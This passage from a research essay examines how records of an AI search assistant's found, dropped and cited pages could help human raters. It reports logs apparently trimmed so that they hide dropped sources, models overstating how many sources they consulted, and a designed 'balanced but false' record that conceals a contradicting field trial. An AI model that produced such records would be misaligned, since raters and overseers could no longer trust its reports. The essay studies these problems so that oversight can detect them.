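One document can be counted in several ways. Suppose a search about heat pumps returns a government report, the model opens it, the software gives the model four passages from it, and the answer cites two of them. The report then counts as one hit, one page, four passages and two citations. If the record shows one page read and two sources used, the eligibility equation has a residual of +1, although nothing went wrong.

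The simplest rule is to count pages in every box and report passages on a separate line. Cloudflare's *Show source citations in responses*, a guide for developers who build search tools, similarly groups repeated passages into one citation per source document.

Web requests are a poor measure of how many pages an assistant has read. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI services about pages on websites they had set up, then read the sites' access logs. A question led to a median of one request from OpenAI's service, one from Anthropic's and six from xAI's, which sends several at once. All three services also keep copies of pages and reuse them for other users, so a model can read a page without any new request. A count of requests could therefore show six pages for one answer and none for another, even if the model read one page in each case. A better method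 would count a page as read when its text reaches the model, wherever the text came from.

The PRISMA template also has no path for a source that the model uses without opening. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), which compares search services for AI agents, includes a question about how often the singer Blake Shelton won as a coach on *The Voice* between 2015 and 2023. The correct answer in the key is five, but the agent answered nine with all three search services. In one run it made a single search, opened no pages and answered from the search results alone.

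If an assistant answers from search snippets without opening any pages, a record of pages read would omit the sources it used. Adding the outcome "used from the snippet" solves this. If the search returned ten hits and the model relied on two snippets, then 10 = 8 dropped + 2 used from the snippet + 0 opened. Raters would also want this count because a snippet can easily leave out the dates a question depends on.

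### When two addresses lead to the same page

A link in a newsletter often has a tracking tag at the end, so one page can turn up in a search under two addresses. Chen and colleagues found that the services they tested treat addresses with different tags as different pages, so a log that copies the addresses will list the page twice.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) removes tracking codes, the "www." prefix, any final slash and any fragment (the part that points to a place within the page) from each web address before counting. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, went further and removed all parameters, meaning everything after the question mark. That is easier to program but can merge different pages. For example, if a forum identifies each thread by a number after the question mark, ten threads are counted as one source. The first rule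 seems safer for a flow record.

Neither rule helps when two sites publish the same press release. Software can find exact copies by comparing the text, and it can flag near copies for a person to check.

The text at a web address can also change. Chen and colleagues found that after a page changes, answers can still reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day. The log could store a fingerprint of the text the model received, a short code computed from the text that changes when the text does. Anyone who opens the page later could then check whether the text is the same.

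### Repeated rounds of search

An assistant may drop a page in its first round of searching and open it in the second. Suppose the first round returns pages A to E, and the assistant opens A and B and drops the other three. The second round returns C, F and G, and the assistant opens C and drops F and G.

If the software counts every decision, it records eight hits, one repeat, seven pages screened, five dropped and three opened. The screening equation then has a residual of +1, because 7 − 5 = 2 but three pages were opened. Page C was counted as both dropped and opened. Counting only each page's final outcome corrects this, since four pages are then dropped (D, E, F and G) and 7 − 4 = 3.

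In PRISMA guidance for human teams, Rethlefsen and Page recommend that a team rerunning a search before publication add the results for each database into one total and put the separate counts in a supplement. An assistant's record could similarly give one total for all rounds and list the rounds below it.

Even a correct total describes only one run. For *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests several times a day to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. On average, about two thirds of the pages cited in one answer appeared again in another from the same day. The company behind the study sells measurements of this kind. The study measured citations rather than hits, but a rater who repeats an assistant's search should probably expect different counts too, and the difference doesn't mean the original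 record was wrong.

### Several agents searching at once

Some assistants split a question among several agents and combine their findings. The sum of the agents' records can be wrong even when it balances. It will always balance if each record does, because the equations involve only addition and subtraction.

Suppose three agents each get ten hits, open four pages and use one. Their hits overlap only in one field trial, which all three open. Two drop it and the third uses it.

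| Stage | Sum of the three records | One shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30 | 30 |
| Repeats | 0 | 2 |
| Screened | 30 | 28 |
| Dropped on the snippet | 18 | 18 |
| Read | 12 | 10 |
| Dropped after reading | 9 | 7 |
| Used | 3 | 3 |

Both columns balance, but the first counts two more pages than the agents read. To avoid this, the agents need a shared list with one entry per page. Each page's outcome should be the furthest stage it reached with any agent. The list should also keep the reasons agents gave for rejecting a page. A rater would want to know if two of the three agents dropped the field trial as unreliable and the answer depends on it.

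### Results removed before the model sees them

A search engine may report two million matches for a query but return only ten. Human reviewers using PRISMA also have to decide which number to record. Google and Google Scholar make at most 1,000 results available per search, so Rethlefsen and Page say that the number identified should never exceed 1,000 per search. A team that plans to read only the first 100 results enters 100, or the actual number if there are fewer.

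A human team's count also starts after a ranking that nobody on the team can inspect. An assistant's record can start at the equivalent point, with the results the search engine returned to the assistant's software, as long as it includes this starting point and the cut-off.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that Claude can write and run code that further filters search results before they reach the model's context window, the text the model works from. Suppose five searches return 50 results and the code passes on 12. The record could start at 50 and list 38 under automation removals, or it could start at 12. The numbers add up either way, but only the first version shows that the code removed 38 results, one of which may have contradicted the answer. The code may also pass on two paragraphs of a page and discard the rest, so the record has to count a page as kept if any of its text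 gets through.

The search queries can be hidden. Google says that AI Overviews may run several related searches for one question. Mehri and colleagues captured 179 responses from Google's Gemini models with search turned on, and 108 showed no search queries. A record for one of those 108 can't give the number of hits per query, so that line should read "not recorded".

### Answers from training

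A model can also answer from what it learned in training, without searching. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models that could search the web. Perplexity's Sonar searched for every request, but OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched for only 50.3% of them. The answers it wrote without searching averaged over 1,300 characters and had no citations.

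If an assistant answers without searching the web, its flow record would have a zero in every box, and the counts would still add up. Skipping the search may be fine for a question about the boiling point of water, but the record should state "no search" at the top so that a rater doesn't mistake the zeros for a search that found nothing.

Most answers probably mix material from web pages with material from the model's training. Since the training material has no list of pages to count, the record could count sentences instead. If an answer about heat pumps has twelve sentences and nine have a citation, the other three came from the model's memory or from a source that the answer doesn't name. This count is a rough guide, because a model can write a sentence from memory and find a page to support it afterwards. Mehri and colleagues quote Google's statement that its models identify more supporting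 pages "while responses are being generated".

### The attribution gap in 2025

The largest study of the difference between what assistants find and what they cite is by Strauss and colleagues. They used logs from LMArena, a site where people compare two AI models' answers to the same question. The cleaned data contained 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, written by eleven model versions from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

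For each answer, one study calculated an "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages visited minus the number of pages cited. It counted every page in a model's search log as relevant, on the assumption that the provider had already filtered out irrelevant pages. It ignored citations that pointed to nothing or to pages outside the log.

| Median per answer | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
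|---|---|---|---|
| Pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

All of these models are now out of date, so the figures are historical. No page visits were logged for 15.6% of the answers, even though the models were in search mode, and 30% of the answers had no citations. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its answers.

Strauss and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the AI model from that of the topic and length of the answer. For a typical current-affairs question, it predicted about three uncited pages for both Gemini and Sonar, and 0.18 for GPT-4o. When two models answered the same question, each additional page visited brought between 0.19 and 0.45 additional citations, depending on the version, and versions of Sonar alone covered almost that whole range. They conclude that the gap depends more on design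 choices than on technical limits.

They call the gap "exploitation" because publishers get no credit for pages that a model used. To a rater, though, an uncited page may be one that the model was right to drop.

Strauss and colleagues don't believe GPT-4o's result, which looks best in the table. They think OpenAI trimmed the log so that it listed little besides the pages the answer cited. Their evidence is that 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from the log, and that OpenAI's app showed far more website visits in a small test. The missing pages could also have come from the model's training data, so the trimming explanation is plausible but unproven.

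If they are right, GPT-4o's record balanced because the dropped sources had been deleted. If a model reads eight pages, drops six and cites two, its record balances (8 − 6 = 2). If the provider then deletes the six from the log, the record still balances, but it shows two pages read, none dropped and two cited (2 − 0 = 2). The second record also has a smaller attribution gap, so a rater who rewards small gaps would prefer it.

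### What the search interfaces return in late 2026

Developers who build on these models use an interface called an API, which returns the answer and some information about the search. The table shows what four providers return.

| Interface | Information about the search | Sources the answer didn't cite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | Searches, pages opened, searches within a page, and usually the queries | Listed if the developer asks |
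| OpenAI, Chat Completions API | Cited addresses | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Queries, the address and title of each result, and short cited passages | Listed by default |
| Google, Gemini API | Queries, search suggestions and cited addresses | Not listed |
| Perplexity, Sonar API | A list of search results and a list of citations | None in 77 responses captured in July 2026 |

The OpenAI rows follow OpenAI's November 2026 documentation, the Anthropic row *Web search tool*, and the Gemini row Google's October 2026 documentation. The Perplexity row comes from the captures by Mehri and colleagues.

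OpenAI now discloses more than it seems to have done in 2025. Its documentation says that developers can get a complete list of the addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. But it also says the list contains all the addresses "retrieved during a web search", which could include pages the model never opened. In *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, the tester rhyannonjoy got exactly 12 sources from this list in every successful search in March 2026, whatever the setting for how much web content the model received. That looks more like a fixed number of search results than a count of pages the model chose to read.

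Anthropic's interface comes closest to supplying the first few boxes of a flow record. However, it encrypts the text of each result, so a developer can see which page the model received but not the exact words. Developers can also set it to omit results that the filtering code has already processed, and a record built from that response would lack them.

In the Perplexity row, all 1,150 entries in the "search_results" field were cited across the 77 captured responses. A developer might take this field for everything the search found, because the interface has a separate field called "citations". Gemini has a field that Google Cloud describes as supporting references retrieved from the source, and all 741 references in 179 responses were also cited. A flow record built from the Perplexity fields would show 1,150 sources considered, none dropped and 1,150 used, but it would not show what the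 search rejected.

Mehri and colleagues made this mistake when they planned a study that treated Perplexity's field as the full set of search results. They withdrew the plan when they noticed that the two lists were identical. They had already mentioned this in an earlier study, but later internal documents omitted it. They write that a field's name does not establish what it contains.

Mehri and colleagues used an outside service to capture 180 answers from ChatGPT's consumer app. The answers showed 1,481 search results and credited 604 sources, but only five of those sources were among the results. If a flow record counts the other 1,476 results as dropped, five sources should remain. The answers credited 604, which leaves a residual of +599. The visible search results therefore weren't the list from which the app chose its sources.

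A record from a developer interface (API) also can't replace one from the app. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) sent the same prompts to a chat app and its API. On one set of questions designed to test for social bias, only 4% of all the cited web addresses appeared in both the app's and the API's answers.

### Counts from a log and counts from a model

Counting log entries measures what the search software did, but a model may write a number without having counted anything. Even a good log doesn't prevent this. PARIS logs every query with its number of results, but its agents still wrote the conflicting totals that Cruz and colleagues found.

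A low number of citations is poor evidence that a model overstated how many sources it consulted, because it can consult sources without citing them. When the same tester asked an older OpenAI model to describe its own searches, one answer included the claim "12 distinct sources" but had a single citation. The tester treats this as an overstatement, but OpenAI's source list also had twelve entries in the separate runs. Checking whether the claim was false would require a log of the same run.

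Logs contain errors too. In *Web_search_call returns wrong query when multiple searches are performed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking about tax changes in Austria and Romania. The log showed two searches with different sources but the same query, about Austria. Another post, *Responses API*, describes a log that listed sources but no query for five of ten searches. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the query is sometimes missing.

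These faults are easier to deal with than a model's miscounts, which may occur in one answer and not the next. A software bug tends to recur under the same conditions, so an engineer can reproduce it and fix it for every later record.

A more serious limit is that whoever runs the search software decides how much of the log to release. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* used its own search software, so it could keep every request to the model, every raw search result, every page load and the final answer. Users of a commercial assistant get only what the provider chooses to return.

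### A standard search trace

Strauss and colleagues want providers to agree on a standard trace, a structured log of the search process from the first query to the final citations. Each page would have a stable identifier, such as a code computed from its address, and a relevance score from the search system. Anyone with the trace could list the pages the model received, check which the answer cited, and compare the scores of the cited and uncited pages. Free tools such as OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software logs, can already record this, so the main obstacle is getting providers to agree.

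Random checks of dropped sources work poorly when mistakes are rare, but a rater with the scores could start with the highest-ranked pages that the answer didn't cite. Besides the two proposed fields, a complete flow record needs the stage each page reached, the pages that failed to load and the reasons for dropping pages.

Strauss and colleagues argue that providers could charge more for well-documented answers, especially to legal, medical and financial customers. They also guess, without attributing the objection to any provider, that some developers will hesitate unless they get protection from liability or have more reliable search systems.

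A standard would also need outside tests, since a provider could follow the format and still leave pages out. Mehri and colleagues suggest asking questions that should return many results but need only a narrow answer. If every result in the trace is also cited, the trace probably lists only the cited sources.

Chen and colleagues' method could provide a stricter test. They put a unique code on each of their pages, so an answer that contained the code proved that the service had read that page. A tester could do the same and check whether the trace lists the page. This would catch a trace that omits a page the answer clearly used, but not one that omits a page the model read and dropped without mentioning it. To look for pages of the second kind, the tester could check the website's log for a request, but a request shows only that the service fetched the page, not that the model received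 its text.

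## Whether raters would judge answers better with the record

Even a complete and accurate flow record improves ratings only if raters use it well. No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing people a flow record, or a list of rejected sources, beside a finished AI answer helps them judge the answer better.

The closest system, described in *FootprintRAG* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), works on a fixed collection of papers. Before a model writes a summary, the interface shows researchers which passages the software kept and which it discarded. The team first interviewed eight researchers, who said that citations don't make clear which candidates the software excluded. In a user study, the interface helped people recover evidence they might have overlooked. But those people were choosing material for a summary, whereas a rater judges an answer that already exists.

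The other evidence comes from experiments on citations, supporting passages and displays of an agent's steps.

### Trust that citations haven't earned

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer out of ten. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. Some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. After adjustment for demographics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and randomizing them lowered it by 0.27, so even irrelevant citations left a small gain.

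In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and replacing one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference to trust. Li and Aral call this a "veneer of rigor", though the effect is small and one bad link among several is easy to miss.

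Another part of their experiment is more worrying for a record made of numbers. Some participants saw a line giving the percentage of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful. The percentage was random and unrelated to the answer, either between 65 and 95 or between 5 and 35. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low figures, a bigger effect than that of adding links. A flow record with invented counts that add up would also put meaningless numbers beside an answer.

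Honest disclosure can lower trust too. When Li and Aral highlighted doubtful statements in orange, trust fell, even if they also highlighted well-supported statements in green. A record that lists three failed pages might similarly lower the score of a good answer, and training on those scores would then favour assistants that disclose less.

Sources sometimes help people judge answers, but only if people look at them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers.

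### How often people open the sources

In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations of only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and "checking" meant hovering over a number to see the web address. Ordinary users check less often. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a source cited in a Google AI summary in 1% of visits, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*.

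These figures are a poor guide to how trained raters behave, because raters are instructed and paid to check citations. The students in Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, are a better comparison because they were asked to evaluate each answer's accuracy. The study had only twelve students, who used nine AI systems. They checked ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%, yet average satisfaction was mostly above four out of five. If people asked to evaluate accuracy rarely open the cited pages, they seem unlikely to open the dropped ones without a strong prompt.

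### Displays of an agent's steps

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a flow diagram. They compared three summaries of what a web-browsing agent had done: a flowchart of its main actions, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a large technology company used the summaries to decide whether the agent's answers were right. When an answer was wrong, they recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist.

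Participants did different tasks with each design, which may explain part of the gap. But those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a tidy flow record could easily give the same impression.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into a fuller interface and tested it on twelve other people. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which is no meaningful difference in a study this small. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this confidence.

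The flowchart showed actions rather than counts and didn't list rejected pages. Participants in these studies wanted some of what a flow record would add, such as sources the agent hadn't investigated. One described "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search" without being able to check. Users interviewed for *InterDeepResearch* (2026) also found the progress displays of commercial research tools too limited to spot problems. But more detail may not make people more critical. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants who had relevant knowledge the AI lacked agreed with it 77.3% of the time. That rose to 81.3% when they saw a brief version of its reasoning and 81.7% when they saw a long one.

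### What happened when people checked answers

A display can make checking faster but worse, as an experiment with planted errors shows. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages retrieved from it, and the third had an AI's explanation of the answer.

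| Supporting material | Seconds per judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from each group's acceptance rate and overall accuracy, assuming exactly 30% of the facts were wrong. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, which did not differ significantly. The explanations led people to accept nearly everything, which was right for 70% of the answers. A test of flow records that reported only overall accuracy could also miss this over-acceptance.

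*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on paid raters. Jain and colleagues recruited people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web for evidence, and groups of raters saw different amounts of its work. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the search queries and results made no significant difference, and Jain and colleagues think raters may have ignored them. Seeing quoted passages as well raised accuracy to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts removed the benefit, because raters followed verdicts that were wrong.

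A flow record that gives only counts contains even less information than a list of search results, so it will most likely have no effect on a paid rater. A record that quotes the dropped pages is more likely to help. But even quoted passages gave no significant improvement in a later round, after the raters had gained practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Professional raters are probably more like these practised raters.

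None of these experiments tested whether people notice missing evidence. Irons and colleagues gave participants the source of each fact, and Jain and colleagues asked about one sentence at a time.

### Which work needs a person

A script can check the sums in every record and compare the entries with the retrieval log, so a person doesn't need to. When a record passes, the rater should probably see nothing, since a green tick could make a wrong answer more convincing. If it fails, the script should alert someone who can inspect the log, which the rater usually can't.

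Reading the record for an impression of the search is the hardest use to defend. The number of pages read should change how much a rater trusts three supporting citations, as the earlier calculation showed, but in practice raters may respond to how thorough the numbers look. A script could pick out the cases where the breadth of the search matters most, such as a claim of "no evidence" based on a single query.

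The record's most promising use is to help a rater choose which dropped pages to open. The researchers Liu and colleagues interviewed preferred a short list of passages worth revisiting to seeing every discarded one. The list might include, for example, passages that were related to the useful evidence without repeating it, or that came from underrepresented sources. FootprintRAG draws its suggestions from passages that a query retrieved but the ranking cut, and from passages elsewhere in the collection. An assistant's record can supply only the first group, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant pages on the open web.

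An excerpt beside each suggestion would save the rater some work. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that does this for cited papers, so readers can see the evidence before deciding whether to open a source. For dropped pages, a separate model should choose the excerpts, because the assistant could pick harmless ones.

A model could also do most of the reading. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while a majority vote of unaided raters judged 80.6% correctly. Sending people only the 280 sentences (about 15%) where the AI's confidence was lowest raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they also saw quoted passages. Models have improved since, so the share worth sending to a person may now be smaller.

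The same division would suit dropped pages. A model would read them all and send a person those that seem to contradict the answer or that it can't classify. The person would decide whether any contradiction is serious enough that the answer should have mentioned it. People should also recheck a sample of the pages that the model confidently dismissed, particularly if the same model wrote the answer, because it may miss the same things both times.

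### The cost in time and money

At the $12 an hour that Irons and colleagues paid participants, spending one minute per rating on reading the record would cost 20 cents, or $2,000 for 10,000 ratings. Opening five dropped pages for 45.8 seconds each would cost 76 cents per rating, or 55 cents if excerpts cut the time to 33 seconds per page. These estimates are low, because participants used each article for five judgments and trained raters earn more.

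The slowdown is large compared with the original task. In Jain and colleagues' first round, unaided raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. Four more minutes per sentence would reduce that to about nine or ten an hour.

Raters should usually check the cited pages before the dropped ones, because a citation that doesn't support its claim is a definite fault, while most dropped pages were rightly dropped. It therefore makes sense to check dropped pages only for a sample of answers and for any other answers that the software flags.

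### Short replies and long reports

If someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and the assistant answers "1889", a rater can confirm the date with one search. A nine-line record would be longer than the answer, and it hardly matters which of forty pages with the same date the assistant cited. One line stating whether the assistant searched is enough.

A long research report depends much more on which evidence the assistant selected. An exploratory analysis by Irons and colleagues gives some support for treating complex answers differently. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the type of supporting material had no significant effect on accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the AI explanation. This suggests that a short display is least adequate for the answers that are hardest to check.

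A single record for a whole report wouldn't help raters much. If an assistant found 400 pages and cited 60, the totals don't show which of the report's claims the other 340 concern. A separate record for each main question would show this, and raters would need to see only the pages that the assistant read and then dropped.

To decide whether an answer deserves a full record, it is better to ask if a different but reasonable choice of sources could have changed it than to go by its length, which is only a rough guide. A one-sentence reply about whether a drug is safe in pregnancy may deserve a full record, while a long list of capital cities doesn't.

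### An experiment with planted omissions

An experiment could settle much of this by giving different groups of raters the same answers with different records. Take the invented heat pump answer, and suppose that one of the seven pages it dropped after reading was a field trial in which heat pumps raised bills in draughty houses. Four groups would see these versions:

| Version | Repeat hits | Pages read | Dropped after reading | Used | Field trial listed? |
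|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | – | – | – | – | – |
| True record | 14 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| Balanced but false | 15 | 11 | 6 | 5 | No |
| Unbalanced | 14 | 12 | 6 | 5 | No |

The balanced false record hides the trial by counting it as a repeat hit and adjusting the boxes in between to match. The unbalanced record removes it from the dropped pages but leaves the number read at 12, so one page is unaccounted for and the residual is −1. Each record would link to the dropped pages it lists. A fifth group could see the true counts without the list, to test whether the counts alone are useful.

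Each rater would judge 30 answers, of which ten would be sound. Another ten would omit important evidence that the assistant had read and dropped, like the field trial. The last ten would omit important evidence that the search never returned, which even a true record can't reveal. In the sound answers, the altered records would hide an irrelevant page, so that residuals are equally common in good and bad answers. Each rater should stay in one group throughout, because anyone who notices a residual will start looking for others.

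For each answer, raters would say whether it left out evidence that should change its conclusion, name that evidence, and rate their trust in the answer from one to seven. The software would log the time they took and the pages they opened. The analysis should report the omissions raters caught separately from the sound answers they faulted.

If the true record helps, raters who see it should catch more omissions of dropped pages than raters with no record, and about as many other omissions. If they catch more of both kinds but also raise more false alarms, the record has only made them more suspicious. If raters trust the faulty answers more with the balanced false record than with no record, the sceptics are right about unearned trust. If raters treat the unbalanced record just like the balanced false one, they aren't checking the sums, and a script should do it.

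Each group needs about 385 independent judgments of the relevant answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of omissions caught, at the usual 5% significance level. One person's judgments tend to be similar, and with a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group needs about 730 judgments, or 73 raters judging ten relevant answers each. Four groups would produce 8,760 ratings. At five minutes per rating and $12 an hour, these would cost $8,760, although experienced raters would cost more. The same raters should repeat the test with new answers after a few weeks of practice, since Jain and colleagues found that the benefit of quoted passages disappeared with practice.
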